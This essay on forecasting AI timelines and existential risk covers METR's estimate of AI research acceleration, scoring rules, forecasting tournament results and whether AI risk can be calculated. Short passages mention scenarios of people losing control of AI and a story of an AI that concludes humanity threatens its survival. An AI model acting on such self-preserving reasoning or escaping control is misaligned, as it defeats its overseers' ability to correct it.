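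The project's dates have moved both earlier and later. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the new model appeared. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. If the 65% rate continued, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029.

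On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast much earlier. They wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They changed their minds because of an investigation that METR published on 5 November.

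### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August to October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

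METR's main measurement was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested two possible reasons for the difference. Earlier scores may have understated Anthropic's models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

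METR guessed that AI's help accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't fully check these judgements because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

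Lifland and colleagues converted METR's figures into a speed-up of 1.7 from AI alone, which is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. The conversion is roughly 2 to the power of 0.8, where 2 is METR's overall speed-up and 0.8 is the share it attributed to AI. METR said it would not be surprised by an overall figure nearer 1.3 or 3, which with the same 80% share would give speed-ups of 1.2 or 2.4. A forecast that moves by a year or more because of such a figure is subject to all of that figure's uncertainty, including the uncertainty in the 80%, which METR called a guess.

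An industry's growth can also seem to accelerate when no company in it is growing faster. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But throughout this period, OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold. The total grew faster because Anthropic became a larger share of it. METR's main estimate avoids this problem because it compares one company with its own past.

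### Why feedback makes extrapolation harder

A trend is a good guide to the future as long as its causes stay the same. During most of the period METR's data covers, human researchers did nearly all the work of improving AI, helped by rising budgets and better chips. If AI now does part of that work, the rate of progress depends on how capable AI already is, and the old trend no longer describes it.

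Suppose that every doubling of the horizon makes research 10% faster. Each doubling then takes about 91% (1/1.1) as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, AI would go from a horizon of one hour to one of a working month in 22 months, and its horizon would become infinite after 44 months. But research also tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas. If each doubling requires 10% more research than the last, the two effects cancel, every doubling takes four months, and AI reaches a horizon of a working month in 30 months. If research gets harder at that rate and AI's help doesn't grow, reaching that horizon takes 41 months.

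So the outcome depends on the difference between two rates that nobody knows well. The three cases are almost indistinguishable during the early doublings. The fifth doubling would take 2.7 months in the first case and 5.9 months in the last, but METR could easily miss that difference if its tasks no longer measured the strongest models.

The rest of the research process can also limit progress. If coding takes half of researchers' time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job takes 55% as long as before, so research is about 1.8 times faster overall. Faster coding alone can at most double the speed of research. Further gains require speeding up other tasks, such as choosing what to work on, and METR's November tests found the models weakest at that kind of judgement. Experiments also need chips, and AI can't yet speed up chip production much.

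*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* advises against extending METR's trend much beyond a time horizon of one working month. By then AI may be doing a large share of AI research, which would make the trend underestimate progress. But growth in computing power may slow around 2030, which would make the trend overestimate it. The advice seems sound, and it means the trend is least reliable for the period that most interests people worried about superintelligence.

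### From a date to a risk

A timeline gives the probability that superintelligence arrives by a certain date. A forecaster can multiply this by the probability that it causes an existential catastrophe if it arrives by then. For example, if superintelligence has a 60% chance of arriving by 2035, and a 15% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does, the risk from superintelligence that arrives by 2035 is 9%. This is not quite the risk of a catastrophe by 2035, because the catastrophe could happen later.

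Both factors must refer to the same milestone. If the 60% were the chance of an automated coder, the forecaster would also need to multiply by the chance that superintelligence follows by 2035. If that were 50%, the risk would be 4.5%. News reports often treat dates for AGI, automated coders and superintelligence as interchangeable, so anyone who takes a date from one can easily mix up milestones.

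The conditional risk may also depend on when the system arrives, since an early arrival leaves less time to prepare. The same 9% could come from these figures:

| Arrival of superintelligence | Probability | Risk if it arrives then | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2030 | 30% | 25% | 7.5% |
| 2031 to 2035 | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Total | 60% | | 9% |

If new evidence moved 20 percentage points of probability from the later period to the earlier one, the chance of arrival by 2035 would still be 60%, but the risk would rise to 13%. For someone with these beliefs, Lifland's November update would raise the estimated risk even if it left the chance of arrival by 2035 unchanged.

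Better timelines would still resolve little of the disagreement about p(doom). Raising the chance that powerful AI arrives by 2035 from 30% to 90% only triples the risk. But the sceptics and the worried specialists in *Roots of Disagreement* differed more than 170-fold on the danger once powerful AI exists, and extrapolating METR's trend cannot reduce that difference.

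## How accurate have AI forecasts been?

Superforecasters and specialists who disagree about extinction have also forecast nearer events, such as AI's scores on particular tests, and some of the outcomes are now known. Neither group has clearly done better so far, so these results don't give people a reason to trust one group's estimate of the danger over the other's.

### How to score a forecast

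A single outcome can't prove a probability wrong unless the forecaster said 0 or 100%, so graders need many forecasts. Forecasters are calibrated if events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) tests an AI's forecasts of its own success at proving conjectures. The paper sorts the forecasts into bins, compares the average forecast in each bin with the share that came true, and averages the gaps.

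Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Someone who knows that half the events on a list will happen can be calibrated by saying 50% for each one. A useful forecaster also gives higher probabilities to the events that happen than to the ones that don't, which *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) calls resolution.

Scoring rules measure both qualities at once. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score, in the version used here, is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. For both scores, lower is better and zero is perfect.

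Suppose three people forecast the same ten events, and five happen. The first gives each event a 50% chance. The second gives 80% to five events, four of which happen, and 20% to the other five, one of which happens. The third splits the events the same way but gives them 99% and 1%.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 80% or 20% | 0.16 | 0.50 |
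| 99% or 1% | 0.20 | 0.93 |

The first two forecasters are both calibrated, but the second knows more and scores better. The third knows as much as the second but is overconfident. The third still beats the first, who always says 50%, on the Brier score, but comes last on the logarithmic score, which has no upper limit on the penalty for giving a low probability to something that happens. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, which later forecasts can't offset. Both scoring rules are "proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe.

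### The 2022 tournament, three years on

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known outcomes. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares these outcomes with the 2022 forecasts. Both superforecasters and domain experts had greatly underestimated AI progress.

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
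|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the whole set would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But they were not independent, because the rapid improvement of language models drove all four. The result is therefore closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. For any single outcome, the experts' probability was only two to four times the superforecasters'.

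The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The superforecasters did better on topics such as climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic and the experts more so. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Specialists may expect a lot of whatever technology they study. If so, the experts' forecasts on AI were better partly because a general optimism about technology happened to be right about AI.

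Individual forecasters easily beat educated members of the public, but they didn't beat two very simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Both algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change algorithm but not the trend algorithm.

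The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-run risk. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give systematically higher or lower estimates than the least accurate quarter. So neither the superforecasters' failure to foresee the olympiad result nor their record in geopolitics is much evidence about whether to trust their 0.38% estimate for extinction. With only 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI, luck must account for a good part of each person's score, which could hide a modest correlation. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

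### Forecasts for 2025

People who follow AI closely did better over a shorter period. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, most of whom had found the survey through the AI Digest newsletter or its posts on X, forecast what AI would achieve by the end of that year. They were unusually worried and expected fast progress. Half thought machines would outdo people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, above 10%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the results with the survey's organisers and the AI Futures Project.

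| Quantity | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
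| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median made after it was about 10% too high.

The survey's forecasts were least accurate on revenue. The survey gave an outdated starting figure, but even from the correct one, about $6.4 billion, the two- to threefold annual growth that many respondents expected would have produced at most $19.2 billion, which was still too low. Benchmark scores are probably easier to forecast because their past record is longer and cleaner. This difference matters for estimates of risk, which depend much more on AI's effects in the world than on its test scores.

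Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge the respondents' accuracy, but they were the closest in the survey to catastrophic risk. Most respondents had doubted that models would give people without expertise real help with weapons. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

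Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value. Across seven questions, about 77% of the ranges contained it, close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasters. The share varied by question, from 87% for SWE-bench Verified to 58% for revenue. All 111 people who gave a range for revenue were forecasting the same number, so their ranges test the group against only one outcome.

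People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as people who expected them later. The tournament found the same thing in a very different group. Epoch AI points out that two people can agree about next year's scores but disagree about what those scores mean.

### Grading *AI 2027*

Forecasts without probabilities are hard to grade. The annual State of AI Report has marked 69 of its own year-ahead predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That 48% success rate would be poor if the forecasters had considered each prediction nearly certain, but impressive if they had considered them all long shots.

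*AI 2027* is one continuous story, so its authors grade it by pace, where 100% means that events are keeping to the story's schedule. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo reported a pace of 65%, but the results varied widely between measures. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the $18 billion in the story. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, four months later than in the story. The story had scores on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted rise. METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate grew at 104% of the pace in the authors' forecasting model, but at only 66% of the pace in their published graph, which contained an error.

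The overall figure also depends on how the graders average. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first and got between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 concern computing power, which they thought was too many. The choice affects when superhuman programmers would arrive, which the story puts at 23 months after its publication. At 58% of the story's pace, they would arrive after 40 months, in August 2028, compared with 27 months, in July 2027, at 84%.

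By August 2026 the group put the pace at 70 to 90%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists some clear misses. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, the leading laboratories were less secure than in the story, and the public was much less concerned about AI than predicted. The prediction about public concern was the furthest off, although the authors wonder whether they chose a bad survey to measure it.

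Authors may be lenient when they grade their own work, but the forecasting company FutureSearch was also impressed. Its forecasters had studied the scenario's models before publication and concluded that superhuman programmers would take longer to arrive. A year later, the company wrote that many of the specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality. The scenario has run ahead of events so far, but a forecast in April 2025 that AI would barely change would have been far less accurate. Nobody can yet grade the later chapters that bear on p(doom), in which AI takes over research and people lose control of it.

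### The Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In August and September of that year, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked its members when AI would solve another or substantially help solve one. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance that this would happen by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

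On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about ten thousand AI agents had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite values in a finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that most people take the problem to mean the version without such a force, but the Clay Institute said three days after the announcement that the problem "has apparently been settled". On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, the company's AI. The communities behind the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

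The median expert's 10% forecast for 2027 has a Brier score of 0.81 and a logarithmic score of 2.3, both very poor. But one event can't refute a 10% forecast, and several panellists lowered their early figures because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had a median of December 2035, but it had only 17 forecasters and requires publication in a journal.

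The experts' written reasons are more revealing than their median forecast. Experts with low forecasts stressed that people had solved only one of the problems in 25 years, and that the rest needed new concepts, which they thought language models could not produce. One cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems. Experts with high forecasts tended to cite the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, within about a year and a half. A different company solved it, about two months later than he had predicted.

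The experts had disagreed widely, so some look much better than the median. A quarter had given at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter 10% or less. The proofs are at least five times as likely under the first group's forecasts as under the second's. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) noted in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the panel expected much slower progress than the heads of AI companies did. On mathematics, the company heads were closer to what happened. Proofs are easy to check, though, so the result may not carry over to fields where work is harder to check.

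### Accuracy over longer periods

These forecasts all covered a few years at most, while estimates of p(doom) often run to 2100. Much of the evidence that some people forecast better than others comes from tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored in the early 2010s. Over four years and more than 400 questions, Tetlock's team had Brier scores 25 to 70% lower than those of competing teams, the official comparison group, and a market of intelligence analysts with access to secret information. The questions were about the near future because the sponsors wanted answers soon enough to give the forecasters feedback.

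In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock and three colleagues graded forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on topics where specialists had no advantage to begin with. Some forecasting skill can evidently last for decades, at least on subjects that change slowly, but few people would describe AI as slow-changing.

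Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that accuracy may fall quickly as forecasts look further ahead. They therefore expect the most useful forecasters to be people who revise their estimates well over one to five years, rather than people who can foresee the end of the century. Such forecasters would help governments notice a growing danger, but their short-term skill gives little support to any figure for 2100.

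One way to check a long-range forecast before the outcome is known is to see how it changes over time. People who expect to say 70% next year should say 70% now, so a good forecaster's estimates should not drift in a predictable direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that between Grace's 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the median for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, to 2116.

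A single jump can be a sensible response to news, and ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys. But most other kinds of forecast have also moved earlier, and when many revisions go in the same direction, past forecasters were probably too slow to respond to the evidence. Not every revision fits this pattern, as the *AI 2027* forecasters moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. A date that has moved by decades in a year should have wide error bars.

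### Can anyone measure skill at rare events?

Extinction also differs from the questions in Tetlock's tournaments because most forecasters consider it improbable. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the organisers chose events that seemed to have a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Nobody had tested whether selecting and training forecasters in the same way would help with much rarer events, and the three researchers expected the benefit to shrink towards zero as events became rarer.

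By their rough figures, a typical superforecaster can raise the alarm before 84% of the events that will happen only by also raising it before 50% of those that won't. If half of all the events happen, 63% of the alarms are right. If one in a hundred happens, fewer than 2% are right, even though the forecaster is just as skilled.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that no one could tell from a forecaster's record that they exaggerate rare risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probabilities of a set of events, which are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F reports every probability accurately, but G never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one in a million chance. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a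 95% chance of the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the better Brier score.

The numbers are so large because F and G differ on only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly. F's average advantage in the logarithmic score is about 0.000025 per event, while either forecaster's score varies by about 0.3 from one event to the next through luck. But the calculation assumes that F and G forecast different events, so that either might get an easier set, whereas tournaments usually give everyone the same questions.

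On the same events, F and G get identical scores for the 99% on which they agree, and the luck in those scores cancels out. Only the events with a true probability below 1% matter. On these, F's average advantage is about 0.0025 per event, and the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.05. For a 95% chance that F is ahead after *n* rare events, the expected lead has to be about 1.645 standard deviations:

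0.0025 × *n* = 1.645 × 0.05 × √*n*.

This gives an *n* of about 1,000. Since one event in a hundred is that rare, F and G would need roughly 100,000 events in all, a thousandth of Narayanan and Kapoor's figure. An organiser could also ask only about the rare events. Under the Brier score, F and G would need about 800 rare events instead of a trillion forecasts.

A thousand rare events are enough because G's forecasts imply that about ten will happen, and F's imply about five. If G were right, five or fewer would happen only about 7% of the time.

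Larger overestimates are easier to detect. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events that really have a one in a million chance, almost certainly none will happen. If 1% were correct, there would be only a 5% chance of that. The tournament's two medians for extinction from AI, 3% and 0.38%, are also far enough apart to test in principle. The chance that none of 100 independent events happens is 5% if each has a probability of 3%, and 68% if each has a probability of 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the overestimation of rare risks is "empirically undetectable" is therefore too strong.

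However, the correction doesn't provide a test of p(doom), because we can't observe a hundred independent chances of extinction from AI. An organiser could ask about other rare events, such as coups, dam failures or large cyberattacks, and find out which people exaggerate small probabilities in general, but would have to assume that those people also exaggerate the risk from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this problem with a forecaster who has an excellent record on elections and announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe this forecast, because skill at predicting elections has no obvious connection to aliens.

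Rare AI accidents that fall well short of existential catastrophe would be a closer match to it, and there may soon be enough of them to ask forecasters about. But these questions would still test judgement about systems that people can switch off and repair. Testing forecasts of smaller probabilities also takes more questions. For example, ruling out a rate of one in ten thousand takes about 30,000 independent cases in which the accident never happens.

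Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates of AI risk upwards. The logarithmic score heavily penalises a forecaster who gives a very low probability to something that happens, so they think an unsure forecaster should report the top of their range. This is wrong. The forecaster should report the mean, as Narayanan and Kapoor write in a footnote to the essay. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. Reporting the mean, 5.05%, gives an expected logarithmic score of 0.200, while reporting 10% gives 0.216 (lower is better). The mean is the forecaster's actual probability of the event, so the rule doesn't inflate the estimate.

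### Reciprocal scoring

The 2022 tournament's bonuses for predicting other people's forecasts were based on reciprocal scoring, a method that Karger and colleagues had recommended earlier that year. In the full version of the method, an organiser randomly divides forecasters with excellent records into two separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast.

The method relies on the teams being unable to communicate. A forecaster who can't find out what the other team thinks, but knows that its members are careful and well informed, can best predict their answer by studying the evidence and making an honest estimate. If everyone does this, nobody can gain by doing anything else. Karger and colleagues admit that other stable strategies exist, such as colluding or settling on an obvious number without doing any work, and that organisers have to design the rules to prevent them.

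There is some evidence that reciprocal scoring works on ordinary questions. In tests that included forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies, it produced forecasts as accurate as those from traditional scoring. Those forecasters had data to study, and two careful people who looked at it would have moved towards the same answer. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this holds for extinction from AI, where more effort may not bring anyone closer to the truth.

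They also point out that the 2022 tournament has spoiled the conditions for later ones, because everyone can now look up its medians. Suppose a forecaster knows that specialists gave 3% last time, then finds a new argument that persuades them the risk is 10%. If they expect the other team to miss the argument and stay near 3%, they do best by answering 3%. Someone who has found nothing new would give the same answer and earn the same reward.

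Experts in a subject can also misjudge what their colleagues think about it. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about computers that might have experiences of their own, asked participants to predict the median answer of their own group. Specialists in AI research and policy guessed 32% on average, but their group's median was 50%. Philosophers, scientists and social scientists guessed 33%, and their median was 35%. A reciprocal score, which measures how well people predict others' answers, would have favoured the second group whether or not its median was closer to the truth.

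Karger and colleagues recommend trusting such scores only where they also predict real outcomes. Organisers can check this for forecasts of the next few years, as the questions resolve, but not for forecasts of 2100.

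## Can the future of AI be calculated like a physical event?

People might trust a forecast for 2100 that nobody can score if they trust the method used to calculate it. Astronomers have never seen a kilometre-wide asteroid hit Earth, so they have no track record of forecasting such impacts, yet few people dispute their estimate of the risk. Calculating a similar figure for AI requires knowing what made the physical calculations work and how much of that applies to AI.

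### Five conditions

Asteroid forecasts work because gravity acts the same way on a ten-metre rock and a ten-kilometre one, and will still do so in 2100. The outcomes are easy to list, since a rock either hits the Earth or misses. Astronomers can measure the main inputs, which are sizes and orbits, and predictions don't change an asteroid's orbit. Astronomers can also test their model against small impacts and new surveys, without waiting for a large impact.

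Physical calculations have been wrong or uncertain when one of these conditions was not met. The designers of Castle Bravo had an incomplete list of reactions. The death toll from a large asteroid impact is uncertain partly because nobody can test a model of worldwide harvest failure.

Computer chips obey physics as strictly as asteroids do, so being physical is not enough to make an event calculable. The escape of a virus from a laboratory is also a physical event, yet estimates of that risk differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. Ample data can replace a law as long as the process stays the same. Insurers calculate the risk of car accidents without any law of human behaviour, because they have plenty of past cases and next year's drivers will be much like this year's.

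| Condition | Asteroid impact | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Stable laws | Gravity | Trends in ability, which may change when their causes do |
| A complete list of outcomes | Hit or miss | Catastrophe or not, but nobody can list every route to it |
| Measurable inputs | Sizes and orbits | Computing power and test scores, but not the goals of a future system |
| A process that ignores the forecast | Yes, unless people try to deflect the asteroid | No |
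| A test short of the catastrophe | Small impacts and new surveys | Experiments on present systems, which may not resemble superintelligence |

### Trends without laws

The doubling of METR's task horizon is probably the closest thing AI forecasters have to a law. But Karl Popper warned in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) against confusing laws with trends. Unlike the law of gravity, which depends on no conditions that matter to an astronomer, a trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. A population can therefore grow for a thousand years and then start to shrink within a decade.

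Terrorism shows that we may learn little about extinction from a trend even when we have plenty of data. Researchers listed more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found that the death tolls follow a power law, which looks like a straight line on a graph where each step along either axis multiplies the value by ten. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal extended the line to the whole human population and got a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years.

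titotal advises against taking that number seriously. The line held over three factors of ten, and the extension covers another seven. If it curved down very slightly, the answer could be a thousand times lower. The slope also changed during the period studied, with an exponent that varied between 1.5 and 3. Over seven factors of ten, the gap between those two slopes changes the answer by a factor of 10 to the power of 10.5, or about 30 billion. The astronomers' straight line bent as well, but they could correct it by counting asteroids.

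A similar graph of deaths caused by AI would have far fewer points. titotal expects it would give a very low probability of extinction, but only for current AI, which is not what most people who give high estimates are worried about.

Measurement is a further obstacle. The artist and scholar Dejan Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, argues that nobody can reliably gauge an AI's level of intelligence without a precise definition of intelligence. This objection is weaker than it looks, because people used thermometers long before they understood heat, and METR can time tasks without defining intelligence. It is much harder to measure what a system will try to do once nobody can switch it off, particularly if the system doesn't exist yet.

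### Narayanan and Kapoor's three routes to a number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor find only three ways a forecaster could convince a sceptic of a probability estimate. The forecaster can generalise from past cases, derive the estimate from a theory, or ask the sceptic to trust a personal judgement.

Past cases help predict an event to the extent that the same kind of process produces both. They are an excellent guide to a coin toss. For car accidents, the choice of data might change an estimate by 20%, but the estimate is still good enough for an insurer. Political events are harder to classify, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider extinction from AI much harder still. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none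 of these helps answer the main questions of whether people will develop superintelligence and whether they will lose control of it.

A good enough theory can yield a probability without past cases. In an Arthur Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes says he has exactly a two-thirds chance of catching a thief. He can be this precise because he has worked out that the thief is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel, and the thief's behaviour is otherwise completely predictable. AI forecasters have no comparable theory. Some assume that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far shakier than the assumptions in asteroid models. Even if it were correct, it would only help predict when human-level AI will arrive, not whether people will lose control of it.

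That leaves personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where the middle half of the AI specialists' estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, a factor of 48. Few participants used quantitative models. Some participants speculated that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster, accidentally killing everyone. Others thought it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

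Guesses about probability can also go further wrong than most guesses. titotal notes that someone guessing Tanzania's population knows it is between ten thousand and a billion. A probability, however, can be arbitrarily close to zero. Not knowing much about a danger is no reason to think it likely. In titotal's example, an imaginary friend puts the chance of the Yellowstone supervolcano erupting within 50 years at 5%, because a lower figure would seem overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so the friend's answer is 700 times too high.

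Narayanan and Kapoor describe their argument as empirical. They "largely agree" with Scott Alexander that a unique event can in principle be given a probability, and they accept that better evidence could one day justify a figure for AI. They also call the lack of a reference class "a matter of degree, not kind". These concessions make their position easier to defend, but the last is hard to reconcile with their claim that the proposed reference classes are uninformative. If similarity comes in degrees, then the long list of technologies that didn't cause extinction must be at least weak evidence about AI.

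They don't need the exaggeration to make their main claim. A risk is calculable only if competent people get roughly the same number, and specialists' estimates still differed by a factor of 48 after they had spent months on the question.

### Popper on future knowledge

Popper thought the difficulty went deeper than a shortage of evidence. His argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* runs as follows.

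1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history, so far as it depends on new knowledge.
4. Therefore there can be no science of history that makes forecasts as theoretical physics does.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. A physicist in 1890 who predicted the discovery of radioactivity in full detail would already have discovered it. Popper argued that this also applies to calculating machines, since a machine that works out its own future results has produced them by the time it finishes. If he was right, using AI forecasters would not avoid the problem.

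The first step is hard to deny for AI, because its future depends on techniques nobody has invented yet, including techniques for controlling it. But the argument applies more to predicting the content of a discovery than to predicting that one will happen. When forecasters gave a 20% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2030, they didn't need to know the proof. Popper himself accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under stated conditions.

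So the argument rules out calculating a history of the next 20 years that describes each breakthrough in advance. People can still have credences about the future, but they can't justify them by deriving them from a theory. The chance that people can control superintelligence depends on how well methods that nobody has thought of yet will work, and a theory that predicted this would have to contain those methods.

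Physicists sometimes avoid this problem by finding a limit that holds whatever anyone discovers later. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller didn't know how readily nitrogen fuses, but they knew it could not fuse more often than its nuclei touch. Physics also limits computers, for example through the speed of light. But an AI could be dangerous while staying far within those limits, so they don't give a useful upper bound on the risk.

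### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast is reflexive if making it changes the chance of what it forecasts. Grossi's comparison with nuclear power is an example. After the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, research lost its funding, so the world still relies on older reactors that are harder to control. On this account, fear of reactors made them more dangerous than they would otherwise have been.

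The history is debatable, since nobody knows what the missing research would have produced. But the mechanism could apply to AI in more than one way. In one of Grossi's stories, people try to ban powerful AI and fail. Their attempt makes misaligned AI more likely, because the system that eventually emerges finds records of the attempt and concludes that humanity threatens its survival.

Reflexivity can also make a good warning look foolish. Many people once expected nuclear war to destroy everything within a few decades. Quirk writes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* that they were right about the dangers but wrong about "humanity's ability to decide not to die".

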